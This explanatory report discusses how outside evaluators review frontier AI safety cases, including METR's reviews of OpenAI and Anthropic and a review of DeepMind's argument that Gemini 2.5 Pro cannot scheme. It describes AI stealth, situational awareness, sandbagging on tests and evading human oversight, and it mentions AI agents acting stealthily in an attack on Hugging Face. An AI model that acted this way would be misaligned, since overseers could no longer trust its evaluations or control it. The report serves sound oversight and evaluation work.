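The objection to the word "independent" is partly right. The investigators reached their own conclusions, but OpenAI had a large say in which questions they answered and which facts they published. Withdrawing would have been better if the narrow scope had made their answers misleading. However, METR told readers about nearly all of these limits, and without the investigation the public would have had only OpenAI's own account. OpenAI also improved the terms by inviting the investigators back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, which extended their access from the planned two days to six.

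According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks independent researchers should lead or review investigations of serious incidents. METR also thinks outside experts should be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators more freedom. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

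Their negotiators seem to have been less generous. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), two people familiar with the discussions said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company, might take its secrets to a competitor. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, adds that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

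Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not describe all of its work with evaluators, and that evaluators it had worked with before decided their own methods, findings and publications. Firms that are new to its models need its approval for their reports until they have more experience. OpenAI denied wanting a say over entire reports. It usually removes confidential details, and it lets evaluators tell readers about any large cuts.

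Reuters relied on anonymous sources, but the companies' replies confirm that each keeps some control. Anthropic's reply is hard to reconcile with the veto it held over METR's spring reviews, unless Anthropic meant only that it had never used the veto or has since given it up. Stan mentions a contract, seen by Reuters, that lets evaluators publish developers' confidential details without their consent. If that clause is as broad as it sounds, it gives evaluators more freedom than METR had in any of its 2026 engagements described here.

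Evaluators warned that demands from OpenAI and Anthropic put the independence of their tests at risk, according to Antonelli's *OpenAI e Anthropic querem controlar relatórios de segurança da IA* (2026). A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the information a company most wants to protect can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. For example, an evaluator may need to explain how a model's training could have taught it to deceive people, but the training method may be the company's most valuable secret. In a September letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, some outside experts had already set their own conditions for embedding evaluators at the two companies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

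The negotiators also discussed having company employees observe embedded evaluators, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Observers might prevent leaks, but an engineer is less likely to tell an evaluator about a neglected safeguard while a colleague is listening. The restriction on working elsewhere could be reasonable for individuals. If it applied to whole organisations, each would depend on a single developer, and nobody could compare practices across companies as METR did in the *Frontier Risk Report*.

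Anthropic has a fair reason to check reports by new firms more closely, since these firms are more likely to reveal confidential information by accident. But new firms also have the least reputation to lose by giving in to Anthropic and the most to gain from being invited back. Giving Anthropic a right to approve their reports would be easier to defend if the right covered only confidential information and expired after a fixed number of reports.

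### Payment and other conflicts of interest

METR took no payment for the OpenAI investigation, but it used an estimated $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. METR could not keep the credits as income, so they are a weaker incentive than a fee. But without them, METR could hardly have analysed the transcripts in the time available. A developer that dislikes a review can also offer fewer credits next time.

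Other evaluators do take fees. In September Anthropic appointed Faculty, part of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. According to an article that Stan links to, Anthropic is paying the firm and said in the announcement that this was not how it should work. If a reviewer must accept a fee, the contract should set the amount in advance and require the developer to pay it whatever the review concludes, even if the developer ends the work early. The reviewer may still want to please the developer in the hope of another contract.

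Reviewers can also have ties that don't involve payment. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible and has supported much of the work on catastrophic risks from AI. Readers may suspect such a reviewer of exaggerating danger, or a paid reviewer of playing it down. Either suspicion may be wrong, and both are easier to assess if reviewers disclose their funders, past employers, shares in AI companies and close relationships with the developer's staff.

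### Better evidence against a softer review

Reviewers accept restrictive terms because access lets them find things that the public cannot. These findings can help or harm the developer. In March, METR dropped or downgraded several criticisms after Anthropic answered its questions. One criticism concerned a scan of Anthropic's training tasks for incentives to seek power. Anthropic admitted that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of the tasks, but explained that people had checked those separately. In May, METR discovered an error that nobody could have found in the published report. Anthropic had counted one of the 16 employees in a survey as answering no to the most important question, although that person had never answered it directly.

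Reviewers who want access again may soften their findings without being asked. METR acknowledged in May that its working relationships with companies had affected its judgement calls. It left out some unflattering claims, challenged relatively few redactions, and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. A commenter under METR's post argued that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

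The August investigation is the clearest evidence that worry about discouraging disclosure changes how reviewers behave. METR wrote that its investigators were "consciously aware" that their work might give developers a reason not to invite outsiders after future incidents. This affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though METR stood by its substantive claims and conclusions. It is not known whether harsher wording would have deterred any developer.

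Readers can't see what a reviewer left out, so it is hard to tell how much such caution matters. Some omissions improve a review. For example, the unflattering claims METR dropped in May were weak enough that a good editor would have cut them too. A review becomes biased if the reviewer is stricter with weak claims that embarrass the developer than with weak claims that flatter it. A colleague who doesn't deal with the developer could check for this by reading the deleted claims of both kinds.

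Reviewers can also reduce the pressure through the terms they negotiate. The contract should list the permitted grounds for redaction, such as security and trade secrets, so that a developer cannot remove a finding just because it is embarrassing. It should not give the developer a general veto, and it should let the reviewer announce the review at the start and disclose if the developer withdraws. An outside lawyer or engineer trusted by both sides could settle disputes over redactions. Agreeing on several reviews in advance would also help, because the reviewer would not immediately lose access after one harsh review. None of these terms can force a developer to invite the reviewer again after the contract ends.

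A reviewer with little bargaining power may have to accept worse terms. It should still insist on being free to describe them, as METR and Redwood did with OpenAI, because readers can allow for a restriction they know about. If a developer demands both a veto and secrecy about the veto, the reviewer should refuse, since readers could not tell whether the developer had controlled the review.

### What to tell readers

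A review of Heron could include a short statement like this one:

> The company asked for this review and chose its scope, which excludes emergency fixes. The reviewers read the full test results but only a summary of the incident log. The company could redact security details and trade secrets but could not stop publication. It removed two passages, neither of which affects the conclusions. It paid no fee but gave the reviewers free use of Heron, worth about $5,000. One reviewer worked for the company until 2024. The reviewers hope to assess the next version.

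The difference between full results and a summary is easy to overlook. In its May review, METR thought Anthropic's follow-up questions might have pressured employees to change their survey answers. It had no reason to think this had happened, but it told readers it had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

Reviewers should also disclose what kinds of changes they made in response to the developer. METR reported that, apart from redactions, OpenAI's feedback had led to corrections and to edits for structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. A correction usually makes a review more accurate, but a change of emphasis can hide a serious finding even if every sentence remains true. If the developer's comments led reviewers to move an important criticism from the summary to an appendix, the reviewers should tell readers.

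## Examining the argument and its evidence

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes one way to examine a safety case once the terms are agreed. The six part-time reviewers spent roughly four person-months on the review. They report what they did at each step, what it produced and what they found less useful.

DeepMind's argument rests on two claims. The first is that a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. If both claims are true, Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming, and DeepMind does not have to show that the model's goals are good.

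The claim that harm needs both abilities strongly affects how confident a reader should be in the safety case. Suppose a reader is 80 per cent sure that the model lacks stealth and 80 per cent sure that it lacks situational awareness, and treats the two as independent. The reader should then be 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96 per cent sure that the model lacks at least one, which is enough if harm needs both. If either ability alone could lead to harm, the model would have to lack both, and the reader's confidence falls to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent. No test of the model can settle whether harm needs both abilities, so reviewers have to examine that claim in other ways.

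### Reading alone, then together

Some of the team had never worked on a safety case, so they began by studying how to build and assess one. They suggest that new teams also practise on a small case that others have already reviewed, and compare their findings with that review.

Each member then read DeepMind's paper alone and wrote down any doubts. Reading separately stops the most confident person from deciding what everybody else looks for. The first lists contained many of the concerns that the team later worked out in detail, and members with more experience of AI and safety engineering found more of them than the others did. Reviewers who have a week rather than three months could probably get much of the benefit by asking several experienced people to read the case separately.

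At the end of the project, the team reread its first lists and found a few significant points that nobody had followed up. One was that DeepMind presented its argument as one about what the model could not do, but also relied on human oversight. Two of the reviewers returned to this point in a later project, and *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that DeepMind had really written a control case, one that depends on safeguards around the model. That matters to any company that buys the model, because Google's oversight does not come with it. Rereading the first lists halfway through a review, while there is still time to act on them, would make such omissions less likely.

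### Pinning down the claim and the system

The reviewers next compared DeepMind's top claim with the rest of the paper. In the diagram of the argument, the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". In the abstract, it was "almost certainly incapable" of doing so, and the text dealt only with harm through scheming. Read literally, the claim in the diagram also covers a misaligned model that does damage openly. The reviewers recommended that DeepMind either narrow the claim or add arguments for the other routes to harm.

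The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad wording deliberately. DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm however the model behaved. The comparison had therefore revealed an assumption that needed its own evidence.

DeepMind had not published a description of the system's parts and how they affect one another, so the reviewers made one. It had eleven components, including the instructions given to the AI, its memory, its tools, the monitors and the people who can stop it. DeepMind's tests covered only one of these, the language model at the centre.

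Drawing the system led the team to one of its better objections, that other components may supply an ability the language model lacks. For example, a model that cannot work out how its employer monitors it could still find out if an engineer pastes the security manual into its instructions. Heron's makers might also test the assistant without a memory and then give engineers a version that remembers every review. That version could learn which flaws reviewers tend to overlook.

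### Tracing the routes to harm

A risk pathway is a sequence of events through which a system could cause harm. The reviewers recommend working out one's own pathways and then comparing them with the developer's. DeepMind had considered sabotage of code, of research and of decisions. The reviewers brainstormed more widely and developed four pathways:

- A misaligned model weakens the company's safety tools, and a more capable successor takes advantage.
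- Staff rely on AI so heavily that they no longer understand the systems they are supposed to oversee.
- A misaligned model causes severe harm directly.
- An employee accidentally gives a model far too much access.

The reviewers thought that staff could lose their understanding of their own systems even if the model lacked both stealth and situational awareness and had exactly the goals DeepMind intended. This shows that DeepMind's top claim was too broad, but it doesn't count against an argument about scheming. Accidental access is a bigger problem for DeepMind's argument, because a misaligned model with permission to change important systems might do great damage without hiding much.

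The team also rated how plausible each pathway was. The ratings were generally low to moderate or moderate, but the team thought over-reliance on AI was highly plausible without strong oversight. They did not know what safeguards Google had, so the ratings are useful for deciding what to ask Google but are not estimates of the risk there.

### Searching for defeaters

Two reviewers then went through the argument claim by claim. Each took one branch, listed its defeaters and criticised the other's list. They ended up with about 20 defeaters and noted that DeepMind had already raised about half of them. For example, DeepMind had pointed out that its comparisons with human performance relied on few people, and that an AI might act too fast for humans to respond.

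Reviewers can fairly use a developer's admissions, but they should say where they found them. Otherwise readers will assume that the developer overlooked the problem, and the developer will learn that critics use candour against it. The team handled this well by labelling each admission as DeepMind's. They criticised DeepMind for neither resolving the doubts it had admitted nor explaining why the remaining risk was acceptable.

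A defeater is useful only if somebody can answer it. After surveying 46 papers, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, noted that several published defeaters amounted to "Unless it doesn't work". They propose a standard form that records, among other things, the claim under challenge, the reasons and assumptions behind the challenge, the conditions in which it applies and whether anyone has resolved it. "Heron's reviewers might miss something" would not get far on such a form. A better entry would be:

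- **Claim:** A human engineer reviews every change Heron writes before it goes live.
- **Defeater:** During an outage, engineers can put Heron's fixes live without review.
- **Reason:** An engineer did this in April.
- **Scope:** Outages only.
- **Possible answer:** Records of a review for every emergency fix, or a rule against using Heron's code in emergencies.
- **Status:** Open.

The form also has a place to state how much the defeater matters, so that a long list of small faults doesn't look devastating. Gohar and colleagues recommend keeping the defeaters that reviewers rejected, along with the reasons for rejecting them. Readers can then see that the reviewers considered the developer's side.

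AI can now produce objections much faster than people can assess them. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses 171 AI-generated objections, called defeaters, to two industrial safety cases, one for a car's cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider. People had to judge the quality of these defeaters before the researchers could try to automate the checking. If an outside reviewer publishes a list of AI-generated objections without checking them, the developer has to do it and may reasonably stop reading.

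Some of the faults listed in the review of DeepMind's safety case were breaches of the conventions for diagramming safety arguments. A review should mention such breaches only if they conceal a gap in the reasoning. For instance, DeepMind attached test results directly to claims without explaining why the results supported them. Feakins and colleagues make the same complaint about another AI safety case. The complaint is serious because the missing explanation is often the weakest part of the argument. The conventions also discourage arguments of the form "the system lacks ability A or it lacks ability B". That structure is logically sound if harm needs both abilities, so the reviewer should challenge that premise rather than the "or".

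### The CrowdStrike and Knight Capital examples

DeepMind claimed that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm", and inferred that an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm. It described its evidence as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither. They found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company.

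They offered two counterexamples. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code, sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases people under ordinary oversight made the change without needing to be stealthy, and the usual controls failed to stop it.

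The Knight Capital example does not meet the reviewers' own standard for severe harm. The firm lost less than half of their $1 billion threshold, and nobody died.

Both incidents were also accidents, whereas DeepMind's paragraph was about sabotage. Some forms of oversight work much better against sabotage than against mistakes. The prospect of prison deters an employee from crashing millions of computers on purpose, but it doesn't prevent a typing error. Companies also release many updates, and very few do as much damage as CrowdStrike's did. The CrowdStrike outage shows that a disastrous change can get through, but not that a saboteur could find one and get it through at will.

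The accidents are still relevant to sabotage. If an honest mistake can pass every check, the same change can pass when made on purpose, and the saboteur can call it a mistake afterwards. Fear of prison may also do little to deter an AI. DeepMind would need some other reason to believe its oversight works better against a malicious AI than CrowdStrike's did against an error.

In an appendix, the reviewers mention a third case that avoids both problems. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion, far above the threshold, on positions that one of its traders had deliberately hidden from it. But the trader needed stealth, so the example supports DeepMind's view that stealth matters and casts doubt only on how much of it is necessary.

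The result also depends on what counts as severe. In a separate paper, DeepMind described severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity", but gave no figure. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues later wrote a safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional robot maker, and set its limit for financial losses at $10 million.

| Incident | Above RobotCorp's $10 million? | Above the reviewers' $1 billion? | Did it "significantly harm humanity"? |
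|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Yes | No | No |
| CrowdStrike | Yes | Yes | Debatable |
| Société Générale | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

The CrowdStrike outage refutes DeepMind's claim as worded if a loss above $1 billion counts as severe, because one counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen. It also removes much of the support for requiring top human-level stealth. It does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause such an outage, that Google's controls would fail, or that a saboteur could succeed without any stealth.

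The finding would have been stronger if the reviewers had dropped Knight Capital, moved Société Générale out of the appendix and admitted that CrowdStrike was an accident. They could then have asked DeepMind for evidence about its own oversight, such as a trial in which staff try to get harmful changes past reviewers who don't know they are being tested.

### Weighing the test results

The reviewers also asked how strongly DeepMind's test results supported its claims. They used confirmation theory, which measures support by how many times more likely the evidence would be if a claim were true than if it were false.

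Heron's test shows why the wording of the claim matters. Human reviewers caught all 60 disguised flaws, but they knew that flaws were coming. Suppose the claim is that reviewers who expect flaws almost always catch them, and assume that, if this is true, the chance of a perfect score is 90 per cent. If such reviewers instead miss one flaw in ten, the chance is 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2 per cent. The perfect score is therefore about 500 times as likely if the claim is true, which is very strong support for it.

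Now suppose the claim is that reviewers catch disguised flaws in their everyday work. If the claim is true, the chance of a perfect score might again be 90 per cent. If it is false because reviewers are careless on ordinary days, they might still be careful when warned, and the chance might be 60 per cent. The ratio of the two chances is then only 1.5, so the same result provides very little support for the claim.

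The verdict on DeepMind's evidence was similar. The test results moderately supported narrow claims, such as that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tests. They only weakly supported the claims the safety case depended on, that the model would lack these abilities in deployment.

The number of tests also made the evidence look stronger than it was. DeepMind ran eleven tests of situational awareness, but the reviewers thought nine of them measured essentially the same ability, which left about three distinct tests. They thought only two of the five stealth tests provided meaningful support. DeepMind had also not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. To do this, a model would need some awareness that it was being tested, which is close to the ability DeepMind was trying to rule out.

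The authors found this step the least useful. The two people who did it valued having to look at the evidence from different angles, but said the outputs were "not directly useful", and they recommend it only if time permits. They did not publish point estimates in the main text because the probabilities were highly subjective and the tests overlapped. In the Heron example, the 60 per cent is a guess, and a different guess would change the answer.

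Their verdict in words is still one of the fairest parts of the review. They credit DeepMind with what the tests did show and identify where the argument went beyond them. A reviewer short of time could skip the arithmetic and ask what else might explain each result.

Findings about test results also go out of date. DeepMind expected its case to hold only for the near future. In August 2026 Barrett and colleagues wrote that inability arguments would probably no longer work for the most capable systems, citing the stealth and situational awareness of OpenAI's agents in the attack on Hugging Face. The finding that DeepMind had not justified its reliance on oversight should stay relevant for longer, because developers will depend more on oversight as models become more capable.

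### Building counter-cases

Finally, the reviewers assembled their objections into three counter-cases, none of which argued that severe harm would occur.

- **The tests:** DeepMind's results cannot show that the model lacks the two abilities. The reviewers gave six reasons and argued that any one of them would be enough if it was strong.
- **Human oversight:** DeepMind did not specify who would oversee the model or how. People get tired and come to trust AI too much, and AI can produce more work than they can review.
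- **The company:** Testing a model is not enough without evidence about how DeepMind controls updates, protects its tests from interference and resists commercial pressure.

A counter-case shows how separate doubts combine. For example, an automatic monitor may catch what tired reviewers miss, and alert reviewers may make up for a weak monitor. But if a large volume of AI-written code overwhelms both, the developer has a serious problem. The paper recommends counter-cases both for finding new defeaters and as a basis for discussion with the developer.

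However, parts of these counter-cases would defeat almost any AI safety case. One of the six reasons is that systems capable of severe harm typically need a failure probability of around one in a billion, which testing a model from the outside cannot demonstrate. Even under perfectly realistic test conditions, showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about three billion trials without a failure. The objection is correct, but DeepMind could not fix the problem by revising its paper.

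Feakins and colleagues also argue that AI developers rely too much on testing finished models. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because they don't crash in tests. DeepMind could have said more about its processes, but few AI developers would have satisfied these critics in 2025.

The reviewers attributed the gaps to the state of the field. Saying which gaps they meant would have been fairer and more useful to DeepMind, because a developer can correct an undefined term in an afternoon, but nobody yet knows how to prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

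Feakins and colleagues also warn about "risk cases", a related idea that others have proposed for AI. Britain's Ministry of Defence reviewed risk cases and rejected them. This is only weak evidence against counter-cases, because the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, whereas a counter-case responds to one. But a reviewer who has spent weeks building a counter-case can become as attached to it as the developer is to the safety case, so a colleague should search the counter-case for defeaters too.

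### Research or a basis for deployment

The reviewers were unsure whether DeepMind's safety case was research or the basis for a deployment decision, so they listed 14 possible purposes, including reassuring the public and heading off regulation. They then applied the standards for a deployment decision, under which they rated the case as highly critical and therefore demanded rigorous evidence.

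There are good reasons to think this was too harsh. When the case appeared in May 2025, Google DeepMind described the part of its safety framework on deceptive AI as exploratory. The September version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* called the relevant capability levels "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. A paper that tries out a new kind of argument will have gaps. If critics judge every such attempt as though lives already depended on it, developers have a reason to keep their early attempts private.

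There is also a case for the stricter standard. DeepMind's top claim was about a model in deployment, and the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the paper. Readers could easily have taken the paper as an assurance of safety, and DeepMind could have prevented this with one sentence about the paper's purpose.

Later documents strengthen the case for the deployment standard. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) used the same argument and tests as "an additional way of assessing misalignment risk". It judged Gemini 3 Pro acceptable for deployment but still set no explicit acceptance criteria for this type of risk.

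Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, went further by making stealth and situational awareness a tracked capability level. A model that reaches none of the framework's levels counts as acceptable to deploy, but one that reaches this level needs either adequate safeguards or an assessment that it is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous.

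By the time the review appeared ten days later, the ideas in DeepMind's paper had become part of real deployment decisions. The deployment standard was therefore a reasonable test of whether the argument was ready for that use, but it is much less clear that it was a fair test of what DeepMind had published a year earlier. The reviewers cited neither of the later documents and do not mention asking DeepMind about the paper's purpose, though they were in contact with the company.

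The reviewers' own definition of severe harm raised a similar problem. They needed a definition to test the claim, and they chose sensibly by drawing on a New York AI law and British government guidance on security risks. But a reviewer who sets the threshold also influences which counterexamples succeed, as the CrowdStrike example shows. Reviewers can guard against this by fixing the definition before they look for counterexamples, and by saying which findings would change under another reasonable definition.

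When the purpose is unclear, the simplest remedy is to state both standards and grade each finding against both. Some findings on DeepMind's case might be graded as follows.

| Finding | As research on a new method | As a basis for deployment |
|---|---|---|
| "Severe harm" has no definition | Small fault: others can insert their own | Serious: nobody knows what the claim promises |
| No model of the full system | Moderate: it limits what the tests mean | Serious: tools and memory may add abilities |
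| Narrow tests | Expected in early work, if admitted | Serious: weak support for the main claim |
| No evidence about company processes | Outside the paper's scope | Serious: updates could invalidate the results |
| No evidence that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm | Serious: the method depends on it | Serious |

The finding about oversight is serious under both standards, so DeepMind cannot answer it by saying the paper was only research. A reviewer should probably put this finding first. The other findings show what DeepMind would have to add before relying on the method.

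In the RobotCorp project, the decision affected how strong the safety case had to be. The team first asked whether the company could deploy an AI coding agent, but could not make the case for deployment. They then limited what the agent would do, added safeguards to the design and changed the decision to whether RobotCorp should fund further development. An argument with many gaps can be good enough to justify more research.

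### Attacking the case fairly

The DeepMind reviewers tried to prove the system unsafe, an approach they took from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson and consider a powerful way to counter a developer's confirmation bias. But it can bias reviewers the other way. Someone looking for proof of danger may accept a poor counterexample, as the DeepMind team did with Knight Capital.

One protection is to state the developer's argument in its most convincing form before criticising it. The reviewers called DeepMind's case unusually explicit about its structure and possible defeaters, and described its tests as thoughtful. A restatement should be at least as specific as that praise. For Heron, it would include the fact that reviewers caught all 60 flaws even though staff had asked Heron to hide them. The reviewer isn't ready to criticise the argument until the company's engineers would recognise it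 as their own in the restatement.

The team can also have one member reply to each objection on the developer's behalf. Somebody defending DeepMind would soon have pointed out that the CrowdStrike outage was an accident and that Knight Capital fell below the threshold. The team could then have removed the weaker example. The defender should not be the person who raised the objection, since few people argue well against their own ideas.

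Reviewers should also allow for simplifications, because every safety case needs them. Barrett and colleagues suggest asking whether a simplification is "true enough" for the decision. They examined four from DeepMind's case, including the assumption that AI stealth resembles human stealth, and accepted none for RobotCorp. Three lacked sufficient evidence, and the team had already replaced the fourth. Saying that an assumption lacks sufficient evidence is more useful than saying it is not exactly true, because it tells the developer that better evidence could justify it.

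Trying to write a safety case is a good way to learn which demands are reasonable. In the RobotCorp case, the top claim was that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months was less than one in 10,000. The team had not derived that figure, and listed this as an open defeater. When they compared their work with British guidance on human insiders, they found they had also forgotten that an AI might manipulate employees or help an outside attacker. The case was an unfinished research exercise, but two of the team had criticised DeepMind for similar gaps.

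The DeepMind reviewers also suggest that a company publish a deployment safety case under its own name rather than its employees' names. People find it uncomfortable to give and receive harsh criticism, and it is the company that decides to release the model. Researchers may be reluctant to give up the credit, particularly for a paper that also introduces new tests. If their names stay on the paper, a reviewer can still write that DeepMind has not supported a claim, without mentioning individual researchers.

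## Writing findings that can be checked and acted on

Reviewers who find faults in a safety case need to describe them so that readers can check each one and the developer knows what to fix. For example, in its May 2026 review of the automated research section in Anthropic's February risk report, METR had to make clear that it thought Anthropic's argument was poor but its conclusion was right.

The section covers the danger that AI could automate research and development (R&D). This could speed up technological progress so much that it upsets the balance of power between countries, or gives AI systems with harmful goals the means to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic judged the risk "very low" because Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model covered by the report, could not fully automate R&D in important fields. Anthropic used AI research, the field it knows best, as an early indicator for the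 others.

### Three separate judgements

METR assessed Anthropic's main claims in three ways:

- **Adequacy of information:** Does the report explain its evidence clearly, or could Anthropic easily have removed an ambiguity by sharing more?
- **Analytical rigour:** Does the reasoning support the claim, and does the report describe the strength of its evidence accurately?
- **Agreement with the claim:** Does METR believe the claim, given the evidence in the report and from other sources?

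The results for the three central claims show why METR kept these judgements separate. These results come from the version of the review that takes into account corrections METR expected Anthropic to make.

| Anthropic's claim | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | METR's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, full automation of R&D in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
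| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not rated | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated R&D is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |

METR accepted the premise and the conclusion but was unsure that the premise was enough to support the conclusion. A single overall grade would have hidden this, because a high grade would have suggested that Anthropic had made its case and a low grade would have suggested that the model was dangerous.

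Keeping close to Anthropic's wording also reveals a small gap between its argument that the model's limits made the risk "low" and its overall assessment that the risk was "very low".

### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic relied on a staff survey because its tests were no longer conclusive. Opus 4.6 passed most of the thresholds in one internal set of AI research tasks. For another set, Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would rule out the abilities of an entry-level researcher, and the model scored 0.61. Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to the software and tools around it.

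The Opus 4.6 system card reports that eleven respondents first said this was unlikely, three said it was likely with such improvements, and two thought it was already possible. Several of the five who thought it likely or already possible had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

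The risk report gave only the final result: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." This was the miscount METR discovered in private. After the follow-up, 15 of the 16 put the chance below 50 per cent, but one of the five had never directly answered. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but it doesn't mean the person answered no.

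METR wrote a replacement sentence that reported the 15 answers and the missing one separately, so Anthropic could act on the finding just by correcting its text.

METR considered it a minor fault that the follow-up may have put pressure on employees. Contacting only the five people who gave alarming answers creates another bias, even if nobody feels pressured. If a few of the 11 who said "unlikely" had also misread the question and really thought the model could do the job, Anthropic would not have found out. The follow-up could correct only the mistakes that made the model look too capable. Anthropic could have avoided this bias by contacting all 16.

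#### Why "under 50 per cent" is not "very low"

The lowest answer respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1 per cent would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 49 per cent.

Let q be the chance that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and r the chance of a catastrophe if it could. The risk by this route is q × r. Anthropic gave no figure for "very low", so this example uses one in 10,000. To keep the risk that low, r must be no more than one in 100 if q is 1 per cent, and no more than about one in 4,900 if q is 49 per cent. The survey cannot distinguish between these values of q, and the report gives no estimate of r. Anthropic wrote that the probabilities were hard to assess and that its staff had not agreed on a likelihood.

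More respondents would not solve this problem. If 1,600 employees had all ticked the lowest box, readers would still know only that each put the chance between 0 and 50 per cent. METR therefore rated the small sample a minor fault and the coarse answers a significant one.

Anthropic could reply that replacing an entry-level researcher is a long way from automating a whole field, so r may be tiny. This is a reasonable argument, but Anthropic would have to make and support it in the report. METR also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research without automating all of it, so ruling out full automation does not rule out the danger. For example, if AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results, progress could become much faster even if humans still chose the overall direction.

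METR had other doubts about the survey. Its experiments on how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical that people can judge such effects on their own work. Respondents' estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised their productivity ranged from 30 to 700 per cent, which gives this doubt some support, although their jobs may also have differed. The survey's wording could also have influenced people, since its key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

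### Why METR agreed with the conclusion

METR relied heavily on evidence from outside the report. It had its own measurements of how well Anthropic's models completed long software tasks. Opus 4.6 had also been in public use for months without any credible report that it had largely automated a dangerous field of research.

The lack of reports is weaker evidence than the tests, because an AI company that had used Opus 4.6 to speed up its own research would have had good commercial reasons to keep quiet. The lack of reports is more reassuring about fields in which many unconnected customers were using the model and could have described what it did.

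Anthropic privately gave METR more evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used the model. METR said this was meaningful evidence of lower risk, but that it still needed the outside evidence to consider the risk very low.

Some useful evidence was already public. According to the system card, Anthropic had found a significant number of real research tasks that Opus 4.6 failed but that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. The risk report's table of evidence did not include this finding. The number of tasks and a few examples would probably have been more persuasive than 16 opinions about the next three months. Reviewers can help a developer a great deal by pointing out better evidence that it already has but did not use.

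### Severity ratings

METR gave each fault one of three ratings:

| Rating | METR's test |
|---|---|
| Minor | Very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion |
| Significant | Creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim or sub-claim, but does not affect the key conclusion |
| Critical | Severe enough that it is likely to affect the key conclusion |

Severity ratings show the developer what to fix first. METR originally listed five significant faults and four minor ones. If it had only reported nine faults, readers would not have known that one of them was the word "modest" missing before "scaffolding improvements".

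The ratings alone can also hide how badly the argument failed, because they measure the effect on the conclusion, and METR had other reasons to believe the conclusion. METR found no critical faults, yet said that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish the claim. Without outside evidence, METR would have asked Anthropic for much more information and rated some of the faults critical if the answers had not been good enough.

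Reviewers can avoid this by rating each fault twice, once for how much it weakens the developer's argument and once for how much it changes their own view of the risk. The coarse survey answers might be critical to Anthropic's argument but only significant for METR's conclusion. Anthropic would learn from the first rating that it needs a better argument, and the public would learn from the second that METR does not think the model is dangerous. A single "critical" label could lead to a headline suggesting that METR thinks the model is dangerous.

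The second rating depends on evidence that can change. If METR's later tests had shown that the model was much more capable, the same survey fault could have become critical. Reviewers should therefore name the outside evidence a rating depends on.

### A template for a finding

METR usually quoted or paraphrased a claim, explained what was wrong and rated the fault. It put most of its proposed fixes in a separate list and did not give every finding an explicit level of confidence. A finding that combines all of these elements has six parts, shown here for the coarse survey answers. The confidence level is illustrative, not METR's.

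| Part | What the reviewer writes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | The developer's words, with their location | The risk of catastrophe from automated R&D is "very low" |
| Evidence offered | What the developer cites for the claim | No surveyed employee thought Opus 4.6 met the threshold |
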